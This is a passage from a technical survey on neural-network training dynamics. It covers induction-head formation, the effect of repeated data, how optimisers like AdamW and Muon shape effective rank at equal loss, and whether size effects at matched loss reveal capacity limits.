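Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, compared three models with about 1 billion active parameters, using up to ten checkpoints of each. The table shows when at least three heads first passed the test for induction, which required 50 times the baseline attention:

| Model | Training text | Earliest checkpoint available | Three induction heads by |
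|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | The Pile | 2 million tokens | 6 billion tokens |
| OLMo 1B | DCLM | 2 billion tokens | 23 billion tokens |
| OLMoE, 1 billion active of 7 billion | DCLM | 20 billion tokens | 20 billion tokens |

These figures are upper limits. OLMoE already had the heads at its earliest checkpoint, so they could have formed much sooner. Pythia's strongest head rose from 4 times the baseline at the previous checkpoint in the comparison (1.1 billion tokens) to 172 times by 6.3 billion tokens. This fits the formula from Aoyama and colleagues, which puts the start of the rise at about 0.8 billion tokens for Pythia's settings.

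OLMo does seem to have been slower, since only two of its three final heads had passed the test by 10 billion tokens. Batch size probably doesn't explain the delay, because both models used about 2 million tokens per update. Differences in the training text might explain it, but the architectures differ too, and Xu had only one run of each model.

Abrupt changes can also happen much later in training. Many trained heads become attention sinks, putting most of their attention on the first token regardless of the text. In OLMo, the share of heads that were sinks jumped from 7 percent at 117 billion tokens to 70 percent at 264 billion, the next checkpoint in the comparison. In Pythia and OLMoE, the share rose gradually. The refitted scaling law, which is only a rough guide for a model it wasn't fitted to, predicts that the loss falls by about 0.05 nats between the two OLMo checkpoints. A seemingly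 strict loss tolerance could therefore pair checkpoints with very different attention patterns.

Xu also found that the number of induction heads settled early, but which heads they were kept changing. The earliest and final sets shared only about a third of their combined members. Some heads that lost the induction pattern became sinks and stopped contributing. In one OLMoE head, the pattern fell from 156 times the baseline to 1, but removing the head still lowered accuracy on the induction test by 3.1 percentage points. The head had switched to finding earlier copies of the current token, which also helps with induction, so counting heads by attention pattern alone would miss its contribution.

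### Repeated data as a third factor

Repeating some of the training data changes the loss without changing the network's size or the total number of training tokens, as does changing the optimiser.

Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, trained transformers of many sizes on 100 billion tokens each. Most of the text was unique, but a small part appeared many times. An intermediate number of repetitions harmed predictions most. When 10 percent of the training tokens came from a small sample repeated 100 times, a network with 800 million parameters predicted new text about as badly as one half its size trained without repeated text.

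They explain this with a rough calculation. A normal network with 800 million parameters has a loss of about 2.0 nats, and one with 400 million has about 2.2. If the larger network memorises the repeated 10 percent perfectly and becomes as bad as the smaller one on everything else, its average training loss is

0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.98 nats,

which is slightly better than 2.0. Training can therefore favour memorisation even when it makes predictions on new text much worse. With fewer repetitions, the repeated sample is too large to memorise. With more, it is so small that memorising it takes little capacity.

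Hernandez and colleagues also measured copying, using the loss on a paragraph repeated 11 times, and the prefix-matching score of the attention heads. They expressed each result as an effective size, which is the size of a normal network with the same score. The table shows the results for 3 percent repeated data at the most harmful number of repetitions, along with what these factors would mean for a network with 800 million parameters:

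| Measure | Reduction in effective size | Equivalent normal network |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on new text | At most 1.15-fold | 700 million parameters |
| Prefix matching | 1.47-fold on average | 540 million parameters |
| Copying | Up to 3-fold | 270 million parameters |

Another passage in the paper gives a twofold reduction for prefix matching, which would make the contrast stronger.

Repetition weakened the heads even though it didn't change the network's size or total training tokens. The damaged network also has worse prefix matching than a normal network with 700 million parameters, although it is slightly larger and the two have the same loss on new text and the same number of training tokens. Size, total tokens and loss therefore can't explain the weaker heads, which leaves the repeated data itself.

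Repetition changes more than the amount of useful text, however, because memorisation also uses some of the network's capacity. In one two-layer network, a head that had learned fixed token patterns seemed to have replaced the induction head. The additional damage to prefix matching appeared only when the repeated share was between 3 and 20 percent, whereas copying suffered disproportionately at every share tested.

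These results measure the strength of induction heads after 100 billion tokens, long after the heads normally form. Their strength appears to depend partly on network size, since an effective size is meaningful only if the score rises with size in normal networks. Size can therefore affect how strong the heads become without affecting when they form. A researcher could study timing by repeating half of the text and saving early checkpoints. If the heads form only after 3 billion tokens of new text, they should appear at about 6 billion tokens in total, but if repeated text is just as useful, they should still appear at 3 billion.

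### What to plot

The researcher should plot S against tokens, loss and size side by side, using the same checkpoints in each plot. For the two networks in the example, the plots would differ as follows:

| Plot | Heads form at a fixed token count | Heads form at a fixed loss |
|---|---|---|
| S against tokens, one curve per size | Both curves jump at 3 billion | The large network jumps at 0.8 billion, the small one at 3 billion |
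| S against loss, one curve per size | The large network jumps at 2.89 nats, the small one at 3.33 | Both curves jump at 3.33 nats |
| S against size, at 1.5 billion tokens | Near zero at both sizes | Near zero in the small network, high in the large one |

The plot against size should include at least one token count before the change and one well after it. If the curve is flat before the change but rises with size afterwards, larger networks form stronger heads but don't form them earlier. Adding a second batch size to all three plots tests whether the number of tokens is itself the cause. If it is, the jump should happen at the same token count for both batch sizes. For induction heads, the formula from Aoyama and colleagues predicts that the jump will move to a different token count.

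## How optimisers reach the same loss with different structure

A network's size, training text, batch size and optimiser can all affect which structures it has at a given loss. Two networks with the same architecture, trained on the same kind of text to the same loss, can arrange their internal vectors quite differently if their optimisers differ, because equal loss is a weak form of similarity.

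### Equal loss, equal predictions and equal mechanism

Two networks have equal loss if their averages over a text agree, even if one predicts common tokens better and the other rare ones.

Equal predictions are a stronger condition than equal loss. Networks that give the same probabilities for every input have equal loss on any text, but equal loss guarantees equal predictions only at the entropy floor.

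Equal mechanism is a stronger condition still, because the networks must also compute their predictions in the same way, so that corresponding changes inside them have the same effects. Researchers can't check this from predictions alone.

*Same Function, Different Mechanism* (Lžičař, 2026) uses modular addition to illustrate how networks can make the same predictions through different mechanisms. Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock. On a clock numbered 0 to 4, 3 plus 4 is 2, because 7 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5. There are 25 ordered pairs to add and five possible answers.

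A lookup table can store five scores for each question, one per answer. A shared rule needs only five scores in total, one for each number of steps above the correct answer, from zero to four, wrapping around after the last answer. Suppose both give the correct answer a score of 3 and every other answer a score of 0. After softmax, both give the correct answer a probability of 0.83 and each wrong answer 0.04, so their predictions are identical for all 25 questions.

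Adding 1 to the lookup table's score for the answer 3 to the question 3 + 4 raises that answer's probability from 0.04 to 0.11 and doesn't affect the other 24 questions. The shared rule uses a single score for every answer that is one step too high, so raising that score changes the answer probabilities for all 25 questions in the same way.

Lžičař's measure counts the independent ways in which the predictions can change. Adding the same amount to all five scores for a question leaves the probabilities as they were, so five scores allow only four independent changes:

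lookup table: 25 × 4 = 100

shared rule: 1 × 4 = 4

On a clock with p numbers, the counts are p²(p − 1) and p − 1. Unlike a count of units, these counts aren't affected by unused or duplicated parameters.

The count depends on which changes the researcher allows. Lžičař trained an ordinary network on the five-number task until it answered every question correctly. The count was 100 when any weight could change and 4 when only changes that treat all questions alike were allowed. Untrained networks gave the same counts. The count is therefore a property of a proposed mechanism, and researchers can't use it to tell which mechanism the network learned.

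Testing a proposed mechanism requires an intervention, but even an intervention can fail to tell two mechanisms apart. Lžičař intervened on small transformers built from known programs by switching off two directions that carry an intermediate result. The correct pair of directions accounted for the effect on held-out inputs almost perfectly, while the other named pairs had relative errors of at least 0.67. But for the final output of each program, all 500 random pairs did as well as the correct one.

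### How AdamW and Muon update a matrix

AdamW, the usual optimiser for language models, updates each weight separately. It divides a running average of the weight's gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient, so weights with small and large gradients move by similar amounts. It also shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Muon updates a weight matrix as a whole. It averages the gradients over recent steps, splits the result into independent directions, each with a strength (its singular value), and sets every nonzero strength to 1. In practice it uses a fast approximation to this last step.

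A small example makes the difference clearer. Suppose the gradient of a 2 × 2 matrix has rows (3, 2) and (2, 3). Leaving out the running averages, the weight shrinkage and the learning rate, the updates have these sizes:

| Optimiser | Rows of the update | Strengths of the two directions |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | (3, 2) and (2, 3) | 5 and 1 |
| AdamW | (1, 1) and (1, 1) | 2 and 0 |
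| Muon | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 and 1 |

AdamW moves all four weights by the same amount, which in this example removes the weaker direction from the update. Muon moves the matrix equally far in both directions. Real AdamW updates are less extreme, but the example suggests why Muon might spread a network's activity over more directions.

Two optimisers related to Muon help isolate which of its features matter. NorMuon adds a separate rescaling for each unit. Dion equalises only some of the directions at each step, a sixteenth of them in Dion (1/16) and half in Dion (1/2).

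### How effective rank grows with width

Liu and colleagues trained a network against a probe, which changed its vectors while keeping almost the same loss. Jha and Reagen kept the ordinary training objective and compared optimisers. Their smaller models have 12 layers and vectors of length 768, and their larger ones have 24 layers and vectors of length 1,024. When the feed-forward stage is four times as wide as the vector, the models have about 160 and 350 million parameters. They varied only the width of that stage, from one to eight times the vector length in the smaller models and from one to four times in the larger ones. The larger models trained on 4.19 billion tokens.

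For each optimiser, they estimated g, the power of feed-forward width to which effective rank is proportional, using the vectors inside the feed-forward stage after its nonlinear step. They also sorted the tokens by frequency into three groups, each covering about a third of the text. The frequent group contains only 30 different tokens, the middle group 1,215 and the rare group 49,059. The values of g for the smaller models, using the participation ratio, were:

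| Optimiser | Frequent tokens | Middle tokens | Rare tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Muon | 0.59 | 0.93 | 1.02 |
| NorMuon | 0.43 | 0.95 | 1.04 |
| Dion (1/2) | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| Dion (1/16) | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.40 |

For rare tokens, going from the narrowest to the widest network multiplies the fitted effective rank by about 2.5 with AdamW and 8.3 with Muon. The contrast is smaller for the entropy form of effective rank, where g is 0.62 for AdamW and 1.03 for Muon. Under AdamW, extra width therefore adds weak directions more readily than strong ones. The larger models show the same contrast for rare tokens, with g at 0.39 for AdamW and 1.13 for Muon.

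These exponents are rough, because Jha and Reagen trained only one network per optimiser and width, and the AdamW points scatter widely around the fitted line. The perplexity of the AdamW networks rose from 31.7 to 32.4 as the feed-forward stage grew from six to eight times the vector length. Wider networks normally do better, so chance differences between runs are probably not negligible.

The comparison also changes more than the update rule for matrices, because the Muon, NorMuon and Dion runs used another optimiser, Lion, for the embeddings and the output matrix. Comparing versions of Dion avoids this problem, since they differ only in the number of directions. Going from a half to a sixteenth of the directions lowered g for rare tokens from 0.88 to 0.40, which is good evidence that the form of the update matters.

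### What happens when the losses match

All of these networks were trained on the same number of tokens, but not to the same loss. At four times the vector length, Muon reached a perplexity of 27.9 and AdamW 34.3, a gap of 0.21 nats in loss. The differences in structure might therefore come from how well the networks had learned.

Jha and Reagen tested this by training AdamW for twice as long, which brought its perplexity close to that of Dion (1/16):

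| | AdamW, 6,000 steps | AdamW, 12,000 steps | Dion (1/16), 6,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 3.15 billion | 6.3 billion | 3.15 billion |
| Perplexity, narrowest network | 38.15 | 34.25 | 34.18 |
| Perplexity, widest network | 32.43 | 28.29 | 29.23 |
| g, all tokens, participation ratio | 0.29 | 0.03 | 0.50 |
| g, all tokens, entropy form | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| g, rare tokens, participation ratio | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.40 |

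The losses in the last two columns differ by at most 0.033 nats at any width, and AdamW's is usually lower. But the longer training moved AdamW's g further from Dion's, so the loss alone does not determine how effective rank grows with width.

This rules out slow learning as the whole explanation, but it doesn't isolate the optimiser's effect, because the longer AdamW run used twice as much text. AdamW's exponents fell with the extra training, so training length has some effect.

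The value of 0.03 is also easy to misread. It suggests that effective rank hardly depends on width, but the measurements for rare tokens show a different pattern:

| Feed-forward width | 4,000 steps | 8,000 steps | 12,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × vector length | 196 | 207 | 179 |
| 2 × vector length | 265 | 277 | 185 |
| 4 × vector length | 416 | 404 | 365 |
| 8 × vector length | 394 | 228 | 246 |

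At the end of training, effective rank rises with network width until the width is four times the vector length, then falls. A single exponent describes this pattern badly. Each row comes from one run, so the decline in the widest network could be peculiar to that run.

The comparison between Muon and NorMuon in the larger models is cleaner, although Jha and Reagen use it for another purpose. Both optimisers used the same number of tokens, and their losses differ by less than 0.01 nats at every width. The researchers trained the models once with rotary position encoding, which gives attention information about the distance between tokens, and once without it. These are the values of g, using the participation ratio:

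| Optimiser | Position encoding | Frequent tokens | Middle tokens | Rare tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | Yes | 1.08 | 1.01 | 1.13 |
| NorMuon | Yes | 1.02 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| Muon | No | 1.29 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| NorMuon | No | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.74 |

Without position encoding, the exponent g for frequent tokens is almost twice as high with Muon as with NorMuon. Size, tokens and loss can't explain this difference, so the cause is either the optimiser or chance. The power law fits well in every case, but each fit uses only four widths, with one run per width. In the smaller models, the same two optimisers have almost equal exponents for middle and rare tokens, so different optimisers don't always lead to different growth.

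The result also depends on where in the layer the researcher measures. In the 350-million-parameter models, the participation ratio before the nonlinear step was 28 for AdamW, 148 for Dion (1/2) and 165 for Muon. After that step it was 547, 989 and 864. The largest ratio was about six times AdamW's before the step but less than twice AdamW's after it. Dion and Muon also switched order, although their losses differ by only 0.013 nats.

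How structure grows with width therefore depends on both the architecture and the optimiser, so results from a single optimiser don't describe the effect of width in general. A researcher who uses only AdamW might report that rare-token effective rank grows roughly as the square root of feed-forward width, while one who uses only Muon would find that it grows in proportion to width.

The optimiser also changes which network sizes reach the same loss. The narrowest Muon network and the AdamW network with six times its feed-forward width have nearly the same perplexity, 31.8 and 31.7, after training on the same number of tokens. If a researcher compared these two at equal loss, the effect of the optimiser would look like an effect of size. This mistake could easily happen with published models from different developers.

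### A theorem at equal loss

*Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (Ruan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that the optimiser affects structure at exactly equal loss, but only for a one-layer classifier that starts with all weights at zero and learns in infinitely small steps without running averages. The classes fall into groups, as dog breeds and cat breeds do. Each input has one component of strength *a* shared across its group and another of strength *b* specific to its class, where *a* is no larger than *b*.

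The classifier's output scores then have two kinds of directions, those that separate groups and those that separate classes within a group. The proof depends on the ratio of their strengths. With n classes per group, it is

Muon: √(n × a² + b²) / b

Adam: 1 + n × a / b

Adam is AdamW without weight decay. Both ratios stay constant throughout training, so the optimisers differ at every loss. With 100 classes per group and a = b, the ratio is about 10 for Muon and 101 for Adam. Muon's scores are more balanced because each of its updates gives both kinds of direction the same strength.

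Ruan and colleagues compare the classifiers when each first reaches a given loss. They use effective rank in its entropy form and the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus that of its closest competitor. For 100 groups of 100 classes and a loss of 0.69 nats, their formulas imply:

| | Muon | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct class | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Share of the remaining probability given to the same group | 2% | 62% |
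| Margin | 8.5 | 5.1 |
| Effective rank | about 1,960 | about 109 |

The two classifiers have equal loss on every input, but they distribute probability differently among the wrong classes. If the input is a beagle, the classifier trained with Adam puts most of that probability on other dogs, while the one trained with Muon spreads it over nearly all the classes. Because the classifiers' predictions differ, the theorem doesn't address whether optimisers can produce different mechanisms behind the same predictions.

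According to the theorem, Muon has the larger margin and the higher effective rank at any loss below that of random guessing, provided there are many groups with many classes in each. This also holds against plain gradient descent, except at extremely low losses. The theorem does not settle whether deep networks behave this way, because they have many layers and practical optimisers use running averages and large steps.

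### Experiments at equal training budget

Ruan and colleagues matched the training budget instead of the loss, so their experiments don't test the theorem directly. They trained two language models, with 124 and 354 million parameters, and two image classifiers, tuning the learning rate separately for each optimiser. In the smaller language model, effective rank averaged 16.0 across layers with Muon and 11.1 with Adam. On text with artificial typing errors, perplexity was 37.9 with Muon and 39.7 with Adam. These figures are averages over three seeds.

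Muon usually reaches a lower loss than Adam with the same training budget, and a network that predicts clean text better will often predict damaged text better too. The Muon network's higher effective rank might also come from having learned more. To separate the optimiser's effect from that of lower loss, a researcher could take an earlier Muon checkpoint, decay its learning rate, and compare it with a finished Adam network at the same loss.

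The image results are a further reason not to treat effective rank as a measure of quality. For a small vision transformer, Ruan and colleagues report:

| Optimiser | Average effective rank | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 1.9 | 54.1% |
| Stochastic gradient descent | 3.4 | 49.2% |
| Muon | 6.9 | 55.8% |

Muon has the highest effective rank and accuracy, but stochastic gradient descent has a higher effective rank and lower accuracy than Adam. Its features also transferred less well to new image tasks than Adam's.

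### Tuning and scale

A poorly tuned optimiser could produce unusual structure because training went badly. Jha and Reagen checked this by trying three learning rates for each optimiser. For rare tokens, the exponent g was 0.32, 0.44 and 0.12 with AdamW, and 0.80, 1.02 and 0.96 with Muon. The ranges don't overlap, so the learning rate alone probably doesn't explain the difference between the optimisers.

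However, they kept weight decay at 0.01 in every run. Kulkarni and colleagues found that weight decay and batch size can change the effective rank of the output matrix, so these settings might affect the feed-forward vectors too. AdamW may also have been at a disadvantage. Ruan and colleagues describe Muon as training nearly twice as fast as Adam, which suggests that AdamW should almost catch up if it trains for twice as long. But in Jha and Reagen's networks with the standard feed-forward width, AdamW's perplexity after 12,000 steps was 30.5, still well above Muon's 27.9 after 6,000. Better settings for AdamW might therefore reduce the difference in structure as well as in perplexity.

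Architecture also affects structure when the optimiser is held fixed. When Jha and Reagen replaced 12 attention heads with 6 larger ones, Muon's loss changed by less than 0.01 nats at every width, but its exponent g for rare tokens rose from 1.02 to 1.39. AdamW's rose from 0.44 to 0.75. The gap between the optimisers stayed about the same, but an exponent measured on one architecture is a poor guide to its value on another.

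The gap didn't shrink with scale either, over the small range tested. For rare tokens, the difference in g between Muon and AdamW was 0.58 in the smaller models and 0.74 in the larger ones, although the larger models covered fewer widths. Models with 350 million parameters are small by current standards, so the difference could shrink or disappear in much larger ones.

Some work on loss suggests caution about how much optimisers differ. Jha and Reagen cite a study by Volkova and others in which optimisers share the same scaling exponents for loss and differ only by a constant factor in efficiency. They also cite large-scale comparisons in which the advantage of optimisers like Muon depends on tuning, scale and how they are evaluated. If optimisers differ mainly in efficiency, switching to a better one affects the loss in much the same way as training on more text. Structure could still differ,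 because networks can have the same scaling exponents for loss but different ones for effective rank.

### Features that improve while the loss stays flat

An optimiser can also change a network's structure within a single run while the loss hardly changes. Kumar (2026) studies this in *Can Representation Learning Decouple from Loss Minimization?* using polar updates, which are Muon updates without running averages and with an exact calculation instead of the usual approximation. The length of a polar update doesn't shrink with the gradient, so near a minimum the weights keep stepping back and forth across it, and the loss can't settle at its lowest value.

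A case with two weights shows how learning can continue meanwhile. Let x and y be their distances from the best values, and let the loss be

x² + 0.001 × y².

Suppose each step has length 0.3. The first weight, x, ends up jumping between 0.15 and −0.15, which keeps its part of the loss at 0.0225. If the second weight, y, starts at 1, it adds only 0.001 to the loss. Each step multiplies y by about 0.998, so after 2,000 steps it has fallen to about 0.02, close to its correct value of 0, while the total loss has fallen by only 4 percent.

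Kumar finds similar behaviour in networks that learn to reproduce the output of a fixed target network, which depends on only a few directions in its input. Kumar's alignment score measures how well the input directions that matter most to the learning network match those of the target. It is 1 if they match completely and 0 if the learning network misses at least one of the target's directions altogether.

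In 33 versions of this task with a single hidden layer, the loss alternated between higher and lower values for thousands of steps. Alignment was still rising during the second half of training in 29 of them, but it ended below 0.2 in three of the versions with many target directions.

In deeper networks, the effect appeared when Kumar froze every layer after the first. With 4 to 24 layers, alignment rose by 0.38 to 0.53, while the average loss over each pair of steps stayed within 5 percent in almost all runs. Once the later layers were unfrozen, they could use the improved features, and the loss began to fall. In networks with one hidden layer, refitting the output weights to the learned directions reduced the loss by a factor of 5 to 11, so the directions were useful but the original output weights weren't yet using them well.

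Two checkpoints from such a run would count as matched under a 5 percent loss tolerance, even though their first-layer features are very different. Tightening the tolerance would help little, because in some runs with one hidden layer the average loss stayed nearly constant or rose while alignment improved. In such cases, the number of training steps indicates the state of the features better than the loss does.

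However, this happens under narrow conditions. The networks are small, and each update uses the whole training set. When Kumar trained the first layer of the deeper networks with plain gradient descent or Adam, the loss fell instead of staying flat. Muon's usual approximation and the momentum settings Kumar tried also disrupted the effect in those networks, so language models trained with ordinary Muon may not behave this way.

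## Whether a size effect at equal loss shows a capacity limit

When a large network has a structure that a small one lacks at the same loss, it is natural to conclude that the small network has no room for it. That conclusion rests on four premises:

1. The two networks have equal losses.
2. The structure measure is fair to both widths.
3. Equal loss means equal progress in training.
4. Nothing but capacity differs between the sizes.

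If all four premises hold, only capacity can explain the difference. Careful matching can ensure the first, and controlling for width largely ensures the second. The other two are about how networks learn, so better measurement can't make them true.

### Equal loss rarely means equal progress

Two networks with the same loss have made equal progress on the task, but one can be much closer to its own limit than the other. In the earlier worked example, where both networks had a loss of 2.97 nats, the small one was 0.36 nats above its limit and the large one was 0.79 nats above its limit.

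The gap matters if a network's structure changes as it approaches its limit. A network with spare capacity can improve by adding features, while one near its limit may have to rearrange the features it already has. At equal loss, a researcher could then be comparing a large network that is still adding features with a small one that is already rearranging them.

Equal loss does imply roughly equal progress in two situations, but these are also where the smaller network is least likely to lack capacity. At the entropy floor, where Liu and colleagues compared their networks, no network can lower its loss much further, whatever its size. Vyas and colleagues found that once networks are wide enough, their loss curves coincide. In both situations the smaller network predicts as well as the larger one, so it has enough capacity for the task. It might still lack the capacity to arrange the same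 knowledge more usefully, but its loss is not evidence of that.

### How features share dimensions

"Room" is also a loose idea, because superposition lets a network represent more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, which can cause errors called interference. The smallest case has two features, A and B, and one dimension. When A is present, the network's number goes up by 1, and when B is present, it goes down by 1. To read A, the network keeps the number if it is positive and otherwise returns zero. To read B, it flips the sign first. Both readings are right unless A and B occur together, when they cancel and the network misses both. If each feature occurs independently in 1 percent of inputs, the network misses A in 1 percent of the inputs that contain it.

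The method used to read features can strongly affect a comparison between networks of different widths. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, consider two features stored in one dimension. They find that, as the features get rarer, a readout with a cut-off at zero recovers almost all the variation in both, while a purely linear readout always misses at least half the variation in each. Suppose a researcher estimates the strength of each feature with a linear formula. A wide network that gives features A and B a dimension each can score 1.0, while a narrow one that stores them together scores at most 0.5, although it has both features and can read them. The structure measure is then biased against the narrow network, even if its chance level is the same at both widths.

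The survey also lists seven different quantities that go by the name of capacity. One of them, which Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, use to analyse superposition, belongs to a single feature and is easier to think of as its share of a dimension. If wᵢ is the direction in which the network stores feature i, then

share of feature i = (wᵢ · wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)², summed over all features j.

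A feature that overlaps with no other has a share of 1. A and B each have a share of one half, because each overlaps completely with the other. The shares can't add up to more than the number of dimensions, so once they reach that limit, one feature's share can grow only if another's shrinks.

### An example with 100 features

Suppose a task has 100 equally important features. Each feature adds 1 unit to the loss if the network hasn't stored it and nothing if the network gives it its own dimension.

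A narrow network with 50 dimensions has converged. It stores all 100 features, two to a dimension, and interference adds 0.5 units of loss per feature. A wide network with 100 dimensions, whose training stopped early, has stored 50 features, each in its own dimension, and hasn't learned the other 50.

| | Narrow, converged | Wide, stopped early | Wide, fully trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features stored | 100 | 50 | 100 |
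| Features with their own dimension | 0 | 50 | 100 |
| Loss from interference | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Loss from missing features | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Total loss | 50 | 50 | 0 |

The first two networks have equal loss and opposite structures. A researcher who counts stored features will report that small networks learn more of them. One who counts features that have their own dimension will report that small networks can't separate features. A third who measures effective rank will get 50 for both networks if the features are equally strong, and will report no effect of size.

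Only the claim about separation describes a real limit of the narrow network, which can't give each of the 100 features its own dimension. The wide network's shortage of features is temporary. With more training, it learns the other 50 and its loss falls to zero, while the narrow network's loss stays at 50. The matched losses don't show this difference because they combine two kinds of error that respond differently to training.

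### What toy models say about the example

Scherlis and colleagues worked out how an optimal network would divide its dimensions among features. It gives more of a dimension to whichever feature would reduce the loss most, until the gains are equal. Very important features reach a full dimension first, and very unimportant ones get nothing.

In the version they could solve exactly, a feature's share depends on its importance, on a threshold, and on its kurtosis, which is high when the feature is usually near zero and occasionally large. The threshold falls as the network gets more dimensions. For a kurtosis of 7, their formula gives these shares:

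| Importance | Threshold 6 (fewer dimensions) | Threshold 3 (more dimensions) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0.25 |

Widening the network separates one feature from its neighbours and allows the network to represent another that it had ignored. These are effects of capacity in the strict sense, since they are differences between the best weights at each size. At a kurtosis of 3 or less, sharing a dimension between features never lowers the loss, so each feature gets a whole dimension or none.

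In *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained networks to compress 10,000 features into far fewer dimensions and then reconstruct them. On average, 50 features were active at once. All the features were equally frequent and equally important, yet the narrow networks split them into two groups, one with clear directions and one with almost none. As width grew, more features gained clear directions, until at a critical width every feature had one. Even the narrow networks stored more features than they had dimensions, so superposition was present throughout.

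The critical width depends on how many features compete at once:

critical width ∝ active features × ln(all features / active features)

The reason is that leaving a feature out and storing it both add to the loss. In this experiment, leaving a feature out adds about 0.0066 at any width. Storing it alongside all the others adds about 0.88 divided by the width, according to an approximation that Guo and colleagues derive for wide networks. At a width of 1,000, a stored feature therefore adds roughly an eighth as much loss as a missing one. In a narrow enough network, storing every feature would add more loss than leaving some out.

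A converged narrow network may store every feature badly, as in the example, or store some and drop the rest, depending on which side of the critical width it is on. So even if capacity does limit the small network, we can't predict from that alone whether it will have more or fewer features than a large one at equal loss.

These results describe trained networks, so they support the part of the example about the narrow network better than the part about stopping early. *Theoretical Foundations of Representation Learning using Unlabeled Data* (2025) offers some support for the second part, since it describes earlier work in which networks learned their representations in steps, one dimension at a time. However, language models may well learn many overlapping features at once.

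### When no size effect remains

A small change to the example removes the size effect but keeps the capacity limit. If the features have low kurtosis, sharing a dimension doesn't reduce the loss, so the narrow network stores 50 features cleanly and leaves out the other 50. Its loss is still 50, the same as that of the wide network whose training stopped early with 50 clean features.

If both networks favour the most frequent features, they even store the same ones. This is plausible because narrow networks in the toy models of Guo and colleagues dropped rare features first when frequencies varied, and Tigges and colleagues suggest that language models learn frequent patterns first. Every sensible measure would then give the two networks the same score, even though the wide network would learn the remaining features with more training and the narrow one never would.

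Finding no size effect at equal loss doesn't rule out a capacity limit. Capacity can limit how low a network's loss gets, and the loss can in turn determine the network's structure. In that case, the curves of structure against loss coincide for all sizes, though capacity determines where each one ends. Coinciding curves show only that size has no visible effect on structure beyond its effect on loss.

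The comparison is also limited to losses that both networks can reach. If a structure forms only below the lowest loss the small network can reach, neither network will have it at any loss they share. The researcher would then find no size effect, even though the small network can never form the structure.

### Width changes what training finds

The last premise is that the small and large networks differ only in capacity. This is already false in ordinary loss-matched comparisons, because the small network has trained on more text. Even if a researcher could equalise the text as well as the loss, width would still affect which solution training finds among those that fit equally well, meaning it can change the inductive bias.

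*Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (Singh, De Llanza and Buckley, 2026) gives the clearest case, using a task called sparse parity. Every input is a list of D numbers, each either 1 or −1, and the correct answer is the product of k of them. The network has to learn which k matter. With D = 30 and k = 3, there are 4,060 possible sets.

Once the right three are known, a handful of units can compute the answer, however long the list is. Finding them is much harder. Training relies on the gradient, and a unit's gradient contains a usable hint only if the unit happens to respond to a suitable combination of inputs. A varied collection of units is more likely to include one that does. Singh and colleagues prove that, for an idealised learner, the variety needed at the start of training grows as

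required effective width ∝ D^(k−1) × τ²,

up to logarithmic factors, where τ is the size of the error in the measured gradient. Effective width here counts how many really different functions the units compute, so duplicates don't add to it. With k = 3, doubling the length of the list quadruples the width needed for discovery, while the width needed to store the answer stays the same.

A wide network could therefore solve the task where a narrow one fails, even if the narrow one has enough capacity. Averaging the gradient over more fresh examples reduces its error, so by this formula doubling the number of examples halves the required width. The proof covers learners that don't change their first layer when they get no usable signal, which is a simplification of real training. Still, it distinguishes a network with too little room for a solution from one with too few starting points from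 which to find it, both of which might be called "too small".

Width can also affect how much a network's features change during training. *Theoretical Foundations of Representation Learning using Unlabeled Data* describes an experiment that tracked the neural tangent kernel, which measures how an update on one example changes the output for another. The kernel changed less during training in wider networks, although networks of all widths needed almost the same number of passes over the data to converge.

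The parametrisation determines whether this happens and can also affect what a wide network can learn. According to *Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026), an infinitely wide network with fixed features needs an enormous number of examples to learn parities that small networks can compute. Under a scaling rule closely related to μP, an infinitely wide network can learn the same things as a moderately wide one. If a residual size effect disappears under μP, it probably came from the original scaling rule.

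μP doesn't remove every difference, however. When Vyas and colleagues trained image classifiers for many passes over the same 200,000 images, results on the training images continued to depend on width even among the widest networks they tried. On new images, the differences shrank as width grew. A structure that reflects how a network fits its training data could therefore depend on width even where predictions on new data hardly do.

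### Width isn't parameter count

Many comparisons of "size" change depth as well as width, and the two can work against each other. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, trained small language models of 152 shapes. These are some of the shapes with 20 million parameters, all of which processed 1.92 billion bytes of text:

| Layers | Width | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
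| 1 | 1,276 | 1.291 |
| 2 | 916 | 1.145 |
| 4 | 640 | 1.093 |
| 8 | 448 | 1.070 |
| 20 | 296 | 1.057 |
| 48 | 192 | 1.059 |
| 64 | 168 | 1.063 |

The widest network is by far the worst. With a fixed number of parameters, a wider network must have fewer layers, and the widest has only one, so it has no earlier layer's results to build on. All shapes used the same basic training settings. Better tuning for each shape might change the order of those with the closest results, but the one-layer network would probably still be last.

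Parameter count can be even more misleading. A one-layer network with 50 million parameters and a width of 2,000 reached a loss of 1.241. An eight-layer network with 5 million parameters and a width of 236 did slightly better, at 1.234, on a tenth as much text. Someone comparing these two at equal loss would probably find induction heads only in the small one, since ordinary one-layer transformers can't form them. The large network lacks the capacity for induction heads, but widening its one layer or adding parameters to it wouldn't help.

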